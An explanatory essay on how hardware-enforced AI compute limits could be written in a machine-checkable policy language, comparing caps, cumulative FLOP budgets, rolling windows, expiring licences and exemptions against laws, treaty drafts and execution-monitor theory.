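# Stateless Caps and Stateful Cumulative Rules in Policy Languages for AI Chips

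## Five kinds of limit, and where laws and proposals use them

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence by controlling the computing power, or compute, it needs. Developers train large AI models on thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why policymakers keep returning to these chips. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and the arithmetic can be counted. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of computing, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed.

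Laws that use these units rely on companies to file reports or exporters to apply for permits, and regulators mostly take the numbers on trust. Several research groups have proposed moving part of the enforcement onto the chip, so that the hardware stops working when its owner exceeds an agreed limit. The limit would then have to be written in a policy language, which is a notation that a machine can check. The proposals so far give examples of rules but do not yet define the language.

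Anyone designing a policy language needs to know which kinds of limit it has to express. A maximum speed is easy to enforce because the device compares the latest reading with a number. A maximum total requires a record of everything since the count began. An enforcer's state is the information it must keep from earlier moments to make a decision now, and a rule that needs no such information is stateless.

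### How a chip would apply a rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sketches a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, much simpler processor called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the instructions and data passing in both directions, as well as some of the chip's internal activity.

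The guarantee processor then enforces the rules in a short loop. It takes a measurement, such as the number of operations so far or the number of chips on the same network, and compares it with a ruleset digitally signed by whoever has authority over the device, which could be the chip's owner or a quorum of states. It blocks any work that doesn't comply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, also allows for a severe slowdown instead of a full stop. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys, and the designers can add microscopic fuses that destroy the chip as well.

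Many of the proposed rules depend on a licence, a signed message that authorises a chip to do a stated amount or kind of work. Petrie and colleagues argue that a licence with an end date is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls which messages reach the device and could block an order to stop. Blocking a renewal would not help the owner, since the old licence would still expire. A chip whose licence has expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset, a short list of things that are always allowed, such as any work in a cluster too small to be dangerous.

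None of this is ready. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power, as Ansari notes, but engineers built them for debugging, and anyone who can use the firmware interface can access them. Ansari found no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter as of April 2026, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have one.

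The design also has to satisfy governments that distrust each other. Petrie and colleagues offer the guarantee processor as a substitute for an inspector, because it is difficult to find one whom all the major powers would accept. Governments would then rely heavily on the trusted code base, meaning all the code and circuitry that must be correct for the rule to hold: the counters, the program that evaluates the rule, the signature check, the update routine, and the tamper sensors. A flaw in it might let a rival compute more than it agreed to, and a hidden function might let the rival switch off a government's own chips or learn what they are doing. Testing from outside is weak evidence that there is no hidden function, since a backdoor can lie dormant until one particular message arrives. Somebody has to read all the code and circuit designs, which is why Petrie and colleagues want the design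 to be fully open source, and why a small trusted code base is much more useful to rivals than a clever one.

The reading also happens more than once. Under one option in the same proposal, a chip would stop working unless it installed new firmware about every three months, and each new version raises both worries again. By contrast, no authority can reliably force a correction to the baseline ruleset, because its purpose is to guarantee owners something that no authority can take away. A loophole there may therefore stay open permanently.

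A richer policy language makes all of this harder. Petrie and colleagues considered a permanent bottom layer of firmware that would restrict what later updates could do, and judged it difficult for now. The language would have to be general enough to be useful but simple enough for people to work out what counts as a backdoor or a kill switch. Every kind of limit the language includes therefore requires memory, clocks or extra code to inspect.

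### Five kinds of limit in symbols

The speed of computing at moment t is u(t), in FLOP/s. The amount of computing done between moments a and b is U(a, b), in FLOP, which is the integral of u(t) from a to b.

| Kind of limit | Rule | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless cap | u(t) ≤ c at every moment t | The present reading |
| Rolling-window limit | U(t − W, t) ≤ B at every moment t | The total in any stretch of length W, such as any 30 days |
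| Cumulative budget | U(t₀, t) ≤ B, and only a new grant raises B | The total since a starting point t₀ |
| Time-limited permission | u(t) = 0 once t > T, or once U(t₀, t) reaches Q | Work after a stated time T, or after a stated amount Q |
| Conditional exemption | u(t) ≤ c unless someone has shown evidence E | Work without the evidence |

The table uses speed as its example of a stateless cap, but a cap could equally apply to the number of chips in a cluster or the bandwidth between them. An exemption can attach to any of the other four kinds of limit. A permission that ends after a stated amount of use is effectively a cumulative budget, so the fourth row adds only the calendar date to the policy language.

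### Caps on speed and size

The US export controls on AI chips date from October 2022. According to Ansari, they use performance thresholds to define the restricted items in two control classes, 3A090 and 4A090. One measure used for such thresholds is total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 has a rating of 15,824 (989 trillion FLOP/s times 16 bits), according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

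A chip's performance rating is set by its design and does not change with use, so the export threshold is a clear example of a stateless cap. An official can check the rating once, before the chip ships, but the threshold does not limit what the chip does afterwards. Ansari criticizes the controls because they depend on verifying use after sale but provide no way to do so.

These controls are in force, and the US government has just extended them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule, requires a licence for exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply "significant volumes" of compute to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries. That group includes China, and the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues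 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule comes closer to regulating use, but its duties still fall on exporters, foundries and data-centre operators, and no chip enforces them. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the agency never enforced. Petrie and colleagues had counted that framework's security requirements among the pressures that might lead to the development of guarantee processors, so one of those pressures is gone.

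The best-known cap on a whole cluster comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) covered any group of machines in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The owner had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but the provision did not require the owner to limit its speed. A later order revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, as Ansari records, so the 10²⁰ figure is now only a precedent.

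Scher and colleagues propose a far lower threshold. Any cluster with more capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same job. To state this cap, a policy language would need to sum over several chips and combine conditions, but it would still not need a record of past events.

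Two neighbouring clauses of the draft are stateful. One forbids owners of small unmonitored stockpiles from rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, and the other forbids states from breaking up a large cluster to get it below the size threshold. An inspector who sees only today's arrangement cannot tell whether a small cluster was always small or was split from a larger one last week. Even when drafters start with a size limit, they tend to add stateful rules once they consider evasion.

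The draft is a researchers' proposal that no state has adopted, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. Its obligations would bind states, which would then have to bind the companies and people under their jurisdiction. The draft relies mainly on physically consolidating the chips, because Scher and colleagues consider the security features of present chips too limited for anything else. They anticipate on-chip mechanisms that might make consolidation unnecessary, and use an estimate of two to five years for developing them.

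### Totals, and why a speed cap cannot replace them

The EU AI Act uses an amount, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Ansari (April 2026) treats these obligations as existing law. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission revise the figure, which Al Ramiah and colleagues consider useful because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. Executive Order 14110 set a similar threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.

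All of these are cumulative budgets in form, because the count starts with the training run and never goes down. They differ from a budget on a chip in three ways that matter when translating them into machine-readable rules. First, crossing the threshold in the EU Act or the executive order triggers paperwork but doesn't stop training. Second, the total belongs to a model, which may be trained on thousands of chips, so no single chip's counter records it. Third, these laws count only training, whereas a simple counter on a chip also counts inference, the running of a finished model. An H100 at full speed does about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, whether it is used for training or inference.

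The unit of computation also needs a careful definition. The executive order counted integer operations along with floating-point ones. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the raw number of operations and the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, so that a developer cannot shrink the total by changing the number format. A guarantee processor would need to use the same convention in its measurements for any formula over u(t) to be meaningful.

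No existing law is backed by a technical check. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

A speed cap is much easier to enforce than a limit on total computation, but it can only delay the point at which chips reach a given total. Suppose 10,000 chips are each capped at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the full speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Running at the cap, they do 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ FLOP every second. They reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the executive order's threshold for a single model, in 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, without any chip breaking its cap. With half the cap, they reach the same total in about 231 days. In general, N chips capped at c FLOP/s reach a total of B FLOP after B ÷ (N × c) seconds, which is always a finite time.

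One could try to set the cap so low that the wait outlasts the agreement. For a ten-year treaty and the same 10,000 chips, each chip would have to stay below about 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, roughly 3 per cent of an H100's speed, for all work. The owner could still bring the wait below ten years by buying more chips.

Scher and colleagues also rely on delay, but to a lesser degree. They calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers and running at half their theoretical speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which their draft starts to require approval and monitoring. The same chips would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP. They call that "somewhat impractical", which seems fair, and a cap on size can achieve about that much. A patient developer with one unmonitored cluster could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft also bans such a run by law and calls for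 intelligence gathering to find it.

Published proposals are split on which unit to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a taxonomy of verification mechanisms, notes that a compute threshold can be a total in FLOP or a speed in FLOP/s. It compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds four that name figures. These are the draft by Al Ramiah and colleagues, the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The table below gives their figures. Its time columns use the formula above to show how long a cluster exactly at the speed threshold would take, at full speed, to reach the matching total.

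| Proposal | Banned above (total) | Banned above (speed) | Time to reach banned total | Supervised above (total) | Supervised above (speed) | Time to reach supervised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | – | none | none | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | none | – | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s | 7.3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
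| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 116 days | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 116 days |

The banned totals differ by a factor of a thousand. A cluster running at Aguirre's speed limit would reach the banned total in 116 days, the same time as in the worked example, because both figures are ten times larger. The executive order's two thresholds were closer together, so a cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second would pass 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. In each case, the speed threshold delays when a cluster can reach the total, and the total sets the prohibition.

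Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten cover, two include restrictions on a chip's speed or number format. Three include offline licensing through firmware, in which a chip gets a finite allowance of FLOP and, once that runs out, stops or slows down until its owner obtains a new licence. Offline licensing is the clearest case of a cumulative budget meant for hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose proposal is one of the three, note that an owner can get around the limit by splitting a large training run into pieces that each stay within one chip's allowance.

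Any rule on a chip binds only the chips that carry it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds drop. They think outsiders can usually find a facility of about 10,000 H100s, the size in the worked example, if nobody is trying to hide it. They do not rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could stay hidden if someone deliberately concealed them.

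### Limits over a moving window

None of these laws and drafts limits the amount of computing used over a rolling period. The closest is a clause in Scher and colleagues' draft that lets its governing council cap the total annual production of AI chips, so that no state can stockpile them and then leave the agreement. The clause does not cover how the chips are used.

An annual cap may also apply to calendar years rather than to a rolling window. A factory could then make two years' quota in two months, one in December and the other in January. A rolling-window limit prevents this because it applies to every twelve-month period, whatever day the period starts. Limits on computing would have the same ambiguity. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an operator who proves that a set of chips did no AI work during one particular month. Because the proof covers a fixed month, it doesn't show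 what the chips did in the weeks before or after.

A window on use would have some appeal for negotiators because it would allow short runs at full speed, which scientific and commercial users want, but not long uninterrupted ones. Suppose the 10,000 chips of the example may do no more than 10²⁵ FLOP in any 30 days. At full speed they use up the allowance in under 12 days, then stand idle until day 30, when the earliest work starts to drop out of the window. They can repeat this every 30 days, so they reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of the tenth burst, on about day 282. Without the window, they would get there in 116 days. Like a speed cap, the window delays reaching a given total but does not prevent it, so a treaty meant to set a ceiling on total computation would also need a budget.

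### Permissions that expire and exemptions that depend on evidence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains many time limits. States would have 120 days to gather their large clusters into declared facilities, and would update their chip registers at least every 90 days. The provision closest to a time-limited permission lets the head of the treaty's technical body change a FLOP threshold or the maximum cluster size immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. On a chip, the equivalent would be a ruleset that expires on a set date, after which the chip returns to an older one. Petrie and colleagues propose this kind of expiry at the device level, for licences and for whole rulesets. They also suggest binding commitments, in which owners subject their own chips to a rule for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early.

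Some legal deadlines depend on an event instead of a date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 US bill by Sanders and Casar that has not become law, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating with clear rules in place. People who violated it would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, but the bill places no duty on hardware. A clock would not help a chip enforce such a pause, because the pause ends with an event that the chip could confirm only through a signed message. In the terms used here, the pause is a ban with a conditional exemption, and the regulator's signature is the evidence that the condition has been met.

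True exemptions are common. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe. These carve-outs could exceed the 10²⁴ ceiling if supervised. The US rule of November 2026 has two exemptions already in force. Its restriction on remote access does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Companies with headquarters in the United States are also exempt from a new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if certain reports are filed.

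Chips could check some of the conditions in these clauses themselves. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could verify among themselves that they form a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside, and that their owner might then be excused from proving anything more. They also describe workloads that an authority has signed as safe, such as one specific model with specific safeguards, which a chip could run even without a current licence. A purpose such as "medical technology" is harder to verify, because it describes what people will do with a model, and the arithmetic of two training runs with different purposes can look identical.

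The guarantee processor cannot determine where a company is headquartered. Petrie and colleagues concede that their device also cannot determine who really benefits from a piece of work. An exemption based on either fact would require a certificate from an official who had investigated, and the processor could confirm only that the signature was genuine.

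## Theory: what an enforcer must remember for each kind of limit

Guarantee processors are a new idea, but computer scientists have long studied execution monitors, which do the same job. An execution monitor watches a program step by step and terminates it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and file access controls in operating systems work this way. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which rules such a monitor can enforce and what it must remember to do so.

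### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A monitor sees a single run of the program, and only up to the present step. It therefore cannot enforce a rule that compares different possible runs, and it cannot let a forbidden beginning pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. A rule that fits these restrictions is called a safety property, where "safety" means only that some specified bad thing never happens. If G is the set of runs that obey the rule and σ is any run, then G is a safety property when:

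σ ∉ G ⇒ there is a step i such that σ₁…σᵢτ ∉ G for every continuation τ

Schneider proved that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it.

All five kinds of limit pass this test. Each is broken at a definite moment, when a chip goes over its cap, its budget or its 30-day allowance, works after an expiry date, or works without the required evidence. But a small change of wording can produce a rule that no monitor can enforce. Suppose negotiators agreed that chips should average no more than half speed in the long run. An owner who had run a chip at full speed for a year could still comply by slowing it down later, so there would never be a moment at which the chip should stop. A limit of half speed on average over any 30 days would be enforceable.

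Secrecy rules fail for a different reason. Whether a message gives away a secret depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor sees only the message the program actually sends. A treaty clause requiring a chip's usage reports to reveal nothing about the owner's model would have this problem. Designers would have to replace it with a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as a fixed format for every report.

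The theorem also implies that several monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules at once. A policy language can therefore express a ruleset as a list of small rules, and inspectors can read the checker for each one separately. Schneider recommends this over one large rule because people find it easier to understand. An exemption can't be a separate rule, though, because a second monitor cannot restart work that the first has halted. The language has to place the exemption inside the rule that it relaxes.

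### Caps and budgets as machines

Schneider uses security automata to describe what a monitor does. A security automaton has a set of possible memory contents, a starting content, and a table that gives the next content for each step the program might take. If the table has no entry for a step, the monitor terminates the program. One example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and its automaton needs two memory contents, "no file read yet" and "file read".

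A large counter has too many possible values to draw each one as a separate state, so the same paper also writes automata as variables with conditions attached. The table below writes the five limits this way. In the table, x is the size of the next piece of work in FLOP, s is its speed in FLOP/s, and the constants c, B, T and W come from the signed ruleset.

| Kind of limit | What the enforcer keeps | Condition for allowing the work | Change to memory |
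|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless cap | Nothing | s ≤ c | None |
| Cumulative budget | Total used so far | used + x ≤ B | Add x to the total |
| Rolling-window limit | A dated record of use in the last W | recent use + x ≤ B | Add x with its time, drop entries older than W |
| Time-limited permission | Nothing, if it has a trusted clock | time now ≤ T | None |
| Conditional exemption | One bit for "evidence shown" | s ≤ c, or the bit is set | Set the bit when valid evidence arrives |

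An enforcer needs only one memory state to apply a cap, so it stores nothing about past use. To apply a budget of B, it needs a counter. Suppose the enforcer were in the same memory state after two different amounts of use. The owner could then do just enough further work to bring the smaller amount up to B. That work is legal after the smaller amount and illegal after the larger one, but the enforcer would treat both cases alike. It therefore needs a separate memory state for every total from 0 to B, which takes log₂(B + 1) bits, rounded up. For a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, this comes to 87 bits, or 11 bytes.

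The 64-bit counters common in computers would be too small. At an H100's full speed, a 64-bit counter that counts every operation returns to zero after about five hours. An 87-bit counter would last nearly 5,000 years on one chip.

Schneider notes that some rules need memory that grows forever, such as one that compares a variable with the sum of all its past values. A budget avoids this because the enforcer stops the chip at B. Grants that raise B need not enlarge the counter either, if the enforcer stores the unspent balance and the ruleset limits its size.

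A budget takes more work to monitor than a cap. A monitor can safely ignore any step that would leave its memory unchanged. Allowed work never changes a cap monitor's memory, so a simple circuit could compare the speed with the cap and alert the guarantee processor only when the speed is too high. With a budget, every operation changes the total, so something has to count them all. But Schneider also points out that an attacker who corrupts a filter like this circuit defeats the monitor behind it, so the filter belongs to the trusted code base.

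The conditions in the table also assume that x includes all the work. A rule against sending messages fails if its author missed one of the ways a program can send them, and there may be many, some obscure. A budget likewise fails if it leaves out some of a chip's circuits or number formats.

### Monitors that keep part of the history

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) orders rules by the information a monitor needs to enforce them, from rules that need no memory to rules that need the full history. The paper concentrates on a class in between, where the monitor keeps a "shallow history" that records which events have happened so far, but not their order or how often each one occurred.

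Several well-known security rules need no more than this. Under the Chinese Wall policy, a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's, so the monitor needs only the set of files the consultant has already opened. Another rule classifies programs by their behaviour, so a program that opens a network connection counts as a browser and can no longer read the user's files. A chip could treat exemptions the same way. Once an owner had loaded a model under an exemption for inference, the enforcer could refuse training work on that chip. Tracking ten kinds of event would take ten bits.

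A shallow history cannot support a budget, however, because it doesn't count repeated events. The set contains "work" after the first piece of work and is unchanged after the second, so a monitor that allows the second piece must also allow the thousandth. A policy language whose only memory is a list of yes-or-no flags can therefore express many exemptions but no budget for repeated work.

Fong also found that a monitor can enforce more rules if it may erase chosen events from the set. A chip would need this ability for exemptions that an authority can withdraw, because the enforcer has to clear the flag when the evidence lapses.

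The paper also cautions that how much a monitor must remember depends on what its inputs contain. If every event arrives with its position in the sequence attached, a shallow history is enough to enforce anything that a full history can. This matters for chips because a budget can look stateless for the same reason. Suppose a meter on the chip reports "total operations since the start". The enforcer could then compare the current reading with B and store nothing itself, as it would for a speed cap. The 87 bits would be in the meter instead, and rival states would have to inspect and trust the meter as well. "Stateless" should therefore describe the whole device, including its sensors, because the device still needs a counter even when the policy language hides it inside a reading.

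### What a monitor can see but cannot prevent

Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties because the violation comes from an event that the monitor cannot stop. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing and the wait still exceeds the limit. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because halting the program stops the steps.

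*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into an exact condition. It divides events into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable if and only if a run that has not yet started complies, a computer can work out which partial runs are still acceptable, and every violation comes from an event that the monitor could have prevented.

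A monitor can enforce only one of the following two rules about a span of three time units. The first rule forbids anyone to log in for three units after a failure, and the monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until it has counted enough ticks. The second requires the system to deliver something within three units of a request. The monitor can't enforce this rule because a run with no delivery is still legal after three ticks, and the fourth tick, which the monitor cannot prevent, breaks the rule.

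Duties to report have the same form as the delivery rule. A chip cannot enforce "the owner must report every 90 days", because the rule is broken when a day passes, which the chip cannot prevent. It can enforce "no work if the last confirmed report is more than 90 days old", because it can block the work. The same theory explains why Petrie and colleagues preferred expiring licences to orders to stop. A monitor cannot make an order arrive, but it can block work without a fresh licence.

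Later work allows for monitors that can also start actions. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which concerns the European Union's data-protection law, labels each kind of event by whether the enforcer can observe, suppress or cause it. A chip that can cause its own usage reports could send them on time without the owner's help. But if the owner controls the network, the chip can send the reports but cannot ensure that they arrive. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safeguards on AI systems, which can block only events that the system controls and act only on information they observe.

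The five limits largely meet this condition. The passing of time never breaks a rolling-window limit, because old use drops out and the total can only fall. Expiry dates need more careful wording, because a job that is still running at the expiry date T becomes illegal just because time has passed. The enforcer should therefore admit work in short pieces and refuse any piece that cannot finish before T. A device that keeps its own time also has to store it, but a count of seconds over ten years fits in 29 bits.

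Software can sometimes check whether a proposed rule is enforceable before anyone signs it. Basin and colleagues show that this depends on how much the policy language can express. For rules that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check, a program can always decide whether they are enforceable, though in the worst case the time it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the rule. Adding time limits makes the worst case much harder, because a phrase like "7,776,000 seconds" (90 days) is short to write but stands for millions of ticks. If the language allows a stack that can grow without limit, no program can decide enforceability for every rule. This is a good reason to leave such features out of a treaty language, even if engineers could build them.

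Metric temporal logic (MTL) is one notation for rules with time limits. It attaches a permitted span of time to statements such as "p holds until q". Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, identify large classes of MTL rules for which a monitor can detect every violation. Roughly, a rule may use "always", but every "eventually" needs a deadline. They can also translate these rules into monitors automatically. By their account, work on this question for timed rules began only in 2025.

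MTL would cover only part of a chip's ruleset. It can express "no work for 30 days after a tamper alarm", but its basic operators cannot add up FLOP, so expressing a FLOP budget would require extending the logic. Detecting a violation is also easier than preventing one. For example, a monitor can detect a late delivery, but only after the deadline has passed.

### The memory a moving window needs

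A rolling-window limit needs more memory than a budget because old use has to drop out of the total. *Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows* (Datar, Gionis and colleagues, 2002) studies the simplest version, in which a device reads a stream of zeros and ones and must keep a count of the ones among the last N items. A single counter is not enough, because an old item leaves the window at each step and the device needs a record of that item to determine whether to subtract one.

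Keeping an exact count of the ones among the last N items requires memory proportional to N. *Regular Languages in the Sliding Window Model* (Ganardi, Hucke and colleagues, 2024) uses a style of proof that shows why. Suppose two different histories of length N leave the device with the same memory content. If only zeros arrive from then on, the old items leave the window one by one, and at some point the two windows contain different numbers of ones. The device still gives the same answer for both, so at least one answer is wrong. Each of the 2ᴺ possible histories therefore needs its own memory content, which takes N bits. A chip's enforcer that couldn't distinguish two histories would either allow too much work after one or stop the chip too early after the other.

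An approximate count takes far less memory. Datar and colleagues keep the count within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth using O((1/ε) log² N) bits, where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". They also prove that any method this accurate, even a randomized one, needs at least a constant multiple of that many bits. For sums of whole numbers, each at most R, their method uses O((1/ε)(log N + log R) log N) bits.

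Their method groups past 1s into buckets of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the most recent 1s in the smallest buckets. The device stores the time of the latest 1 in each bucket. When there are too many buckets of one size, it merges the two oldest into one twice as large. Only the oldest bucket can straddle the edge of the window, so the device counts half of that bucket and all of the others. That bucket may be large, but the method keeps it small relative to the total.

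The memory an enforcer needs depends on what the rule checks as well as on the length of the window. Ganardi and colleagues studied all rules that a machine with a fixed, finite memory could check on a complete sequence. They found that applying such a rule to the last n items always takes memory that is either constant, proportional to log n, or proportional to n. Checking the latest item takes constant memory. Checking whether an event occurred anywhere in the window takes logarithmic memory, since the device needs to store only the time of the latest occurrence. Checking whether the window begins with a particular event takes n bits, because any item may later become the oldest.

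This result suggests that limits on rare events need little memory. For example, to enforce a rule that allows no more than three emergency training runs in any 90 days, the enforcer stores the times of the last three runs and permits another only if the oldest was more than 90 days ago. With times in seconds, this takes 69 bits, less than a budget counter. The rules that need a lot of memory are those that meter a continuous flow of small amounts, as a limit on FLOP does.

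### One limit enforced three ways

If a machine may do 100 units of work in any hour and does 10 units a minute at full speed, it can use its allowance in ten minutes.

The simplest enforcer has one counter, which it resets at the start of each clock hour. An owner can then do 100 units between 12:50 and 13:00 and another 100 by 13:10, which is twice what the rule allows in an hour. A quota for calendar years has the same gap.

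Engineers often limit network traffic with a token bucket, which needs hardly any more memory. The bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens an hour until it is full. Each unit of work uses one token, and the machine waits when the bucket is empty. In any stretch of L hours, the owner can use at most the b tokens in a full bucket plus the rL that arrive meanwhile. A bucket of 100 with a refill of 100 an hour could therefore let 200 units through in an hour. To guarantee a limit of 100 units in any hour, b + r must not exceed 100. A bucket of 50 with a refill of 50 an hour meets this condition, but a machine that runs continuously gets only half of its allowance. A bucket of 10 with a refill of 90 would suit steady users better but would allow much smaller bursts.

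The third option keeps a separate total for each minute and adds up the recent ones. The oldest minute is partly inside the hour and partly outside, so the enforcer must either count all of it or ignore it. Counting it requires 61 totals (60 complete minutes plus the current one) and ensures that true hourly use never exceeds 100, but the owner loses a little of the allowance because old work is counted for up to a minute too long. Ignoring it requires 60 totals and lets the owner exceed the limit by at most what the machine can do in half a minute, which is 5 units here.

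The excess is small only because the machine's speed is limited. Without a speed limit, an owner could do 100 units at the end of one minute and another 100 just over 59 minutes later, and the totals would not show that both fell within the same hour. Datar and colleagues reject buckets of equal length for this reason, since most of the 1s in a stream might fall in the bucket at the window's edge. A chip has a maximum speed by design, so equal buckets work much better for chips than for data streams in general.

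The enforcer can also record times instead of amounts. It stores the time whenever the machine completes a unit, and it needs only the last 100 times because the limit is 100 units. It counts all of a unit's use at the moment the unit is completed, which can overstate recent use by at most one unit.

| Method | What the enforcer stores | Most work in any hour | Highest steady rate per hour | Largest burst at full speed |
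|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter reset on the hour | 1 total | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Token bucket, b = 50 and r = 50 | 1 level and 1 time | 100 | 50 | about 55 |
| Minute totals, edge counted | 61 totals | 100 | about 98 | 100 |
| Minute totals, edge ignored | 60 totals | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| Time of each completed unit | 100 times | 100 | about 99 | 100 |

The token bucket looks poor in this table because it is enforcing a rule that does not suit it. Negotiators could instead adopt a rule that the bucket enforces exactly with two stored numbers, "no more than b + rL in any stretch of L hours, for every L". A treaty could use this rule to allow a month's work in one burst, followed by a low steady rate.

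### From an hour to 90 days

Treaty windows would be much longer than an hour. Storing a total for each minute of a 90-day window takes about 130,000 entries. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each total fits in 56 bits, so the record takes about 0.9 megabytes per chip. Daily totals take 91 entries, including one for the current day, and less than 800 bytes. The bucket method of Datar and colleagues, with minute timestamps and an error of 1 per cent, needs about 10 kilobytes by their formula.

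The simple daily record takes less memory than the method of Datar and colleagues, even though a theorem shows that their method is the best possible, because the two guarantee different kinds of accuracy. Their method keeps the error within 1 per cent of the actual total, even when the total is tiny. An enforcer only has to be accurate near the limit, so an error of 1 per cent of the limit will do. *Efficient Summing over Sliding Windows* (2016) studies errors of this fixed size and shows that allowing them takes far less memory, in proportion to 1/ε + log W bits for a stream of W zeros and ones. For a chip, the enforcer could store a time for each hundredth of the 90-day allowance, as in the last row of the table. That takes about 2,300 bits, or under 300 bytes, and it works even without a speed limit.

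A computer can easily store any of these amounts, but the record must stay inside the protected enclosure and survive a loss of power. Each rule for rounding the oldest entry also adds code for a rival to read. Daily totals therefore seem the better choice for a 90-day limit, since an inspector can check 91 numbers and their sum by hand.

### Which way the error should fall

Basin and colleagues call an enforcer sound if it prevents every run that breaks the rule, and transparent if it never stops a run that complies. A treaty partner cares mostly about soundness, and a chip owner about transparency. Exact enforcement gives both, but an approximate window has to give up one.

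For a treaty, it is safer to overstate use. Schneider's theory supports this, because a monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces every looser rule that it implies. With daily totals over 90 days, overstating means counting all of the oldest day, so the owner may wait up to 91 days instead of 90 for old use to drop out. This reduces the usable allowance by about 1 per cent. Both sides can calculate the loss in advance, and negotiators who find it unfair can raise the limit by 1 per cent before they sign.

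An approximate method with errors in both directions needs a margin for the same purpose. If the estimate may be wrong by 1 per cent either way, the enforcer has to stop the chip when the estimate reaches 99 per cent of the limit. If the estimate is 1 per cent too high, the chip will have used only about 98 per cent of the limit when it stops.

Understating use can do a treaty partner more harm. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips may do 10²⁵ FLOP in any 30 days. If the enforcer keeps daily totals and ignores the day at the edge of the 30-day window, the owner can exceed the limit by up to half a day's work at full speed, or about 4 per cent. If the enforcer instead resets a counter every 30 days, the owner can run the chips continuously for 23 days around the reset and do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the limit.

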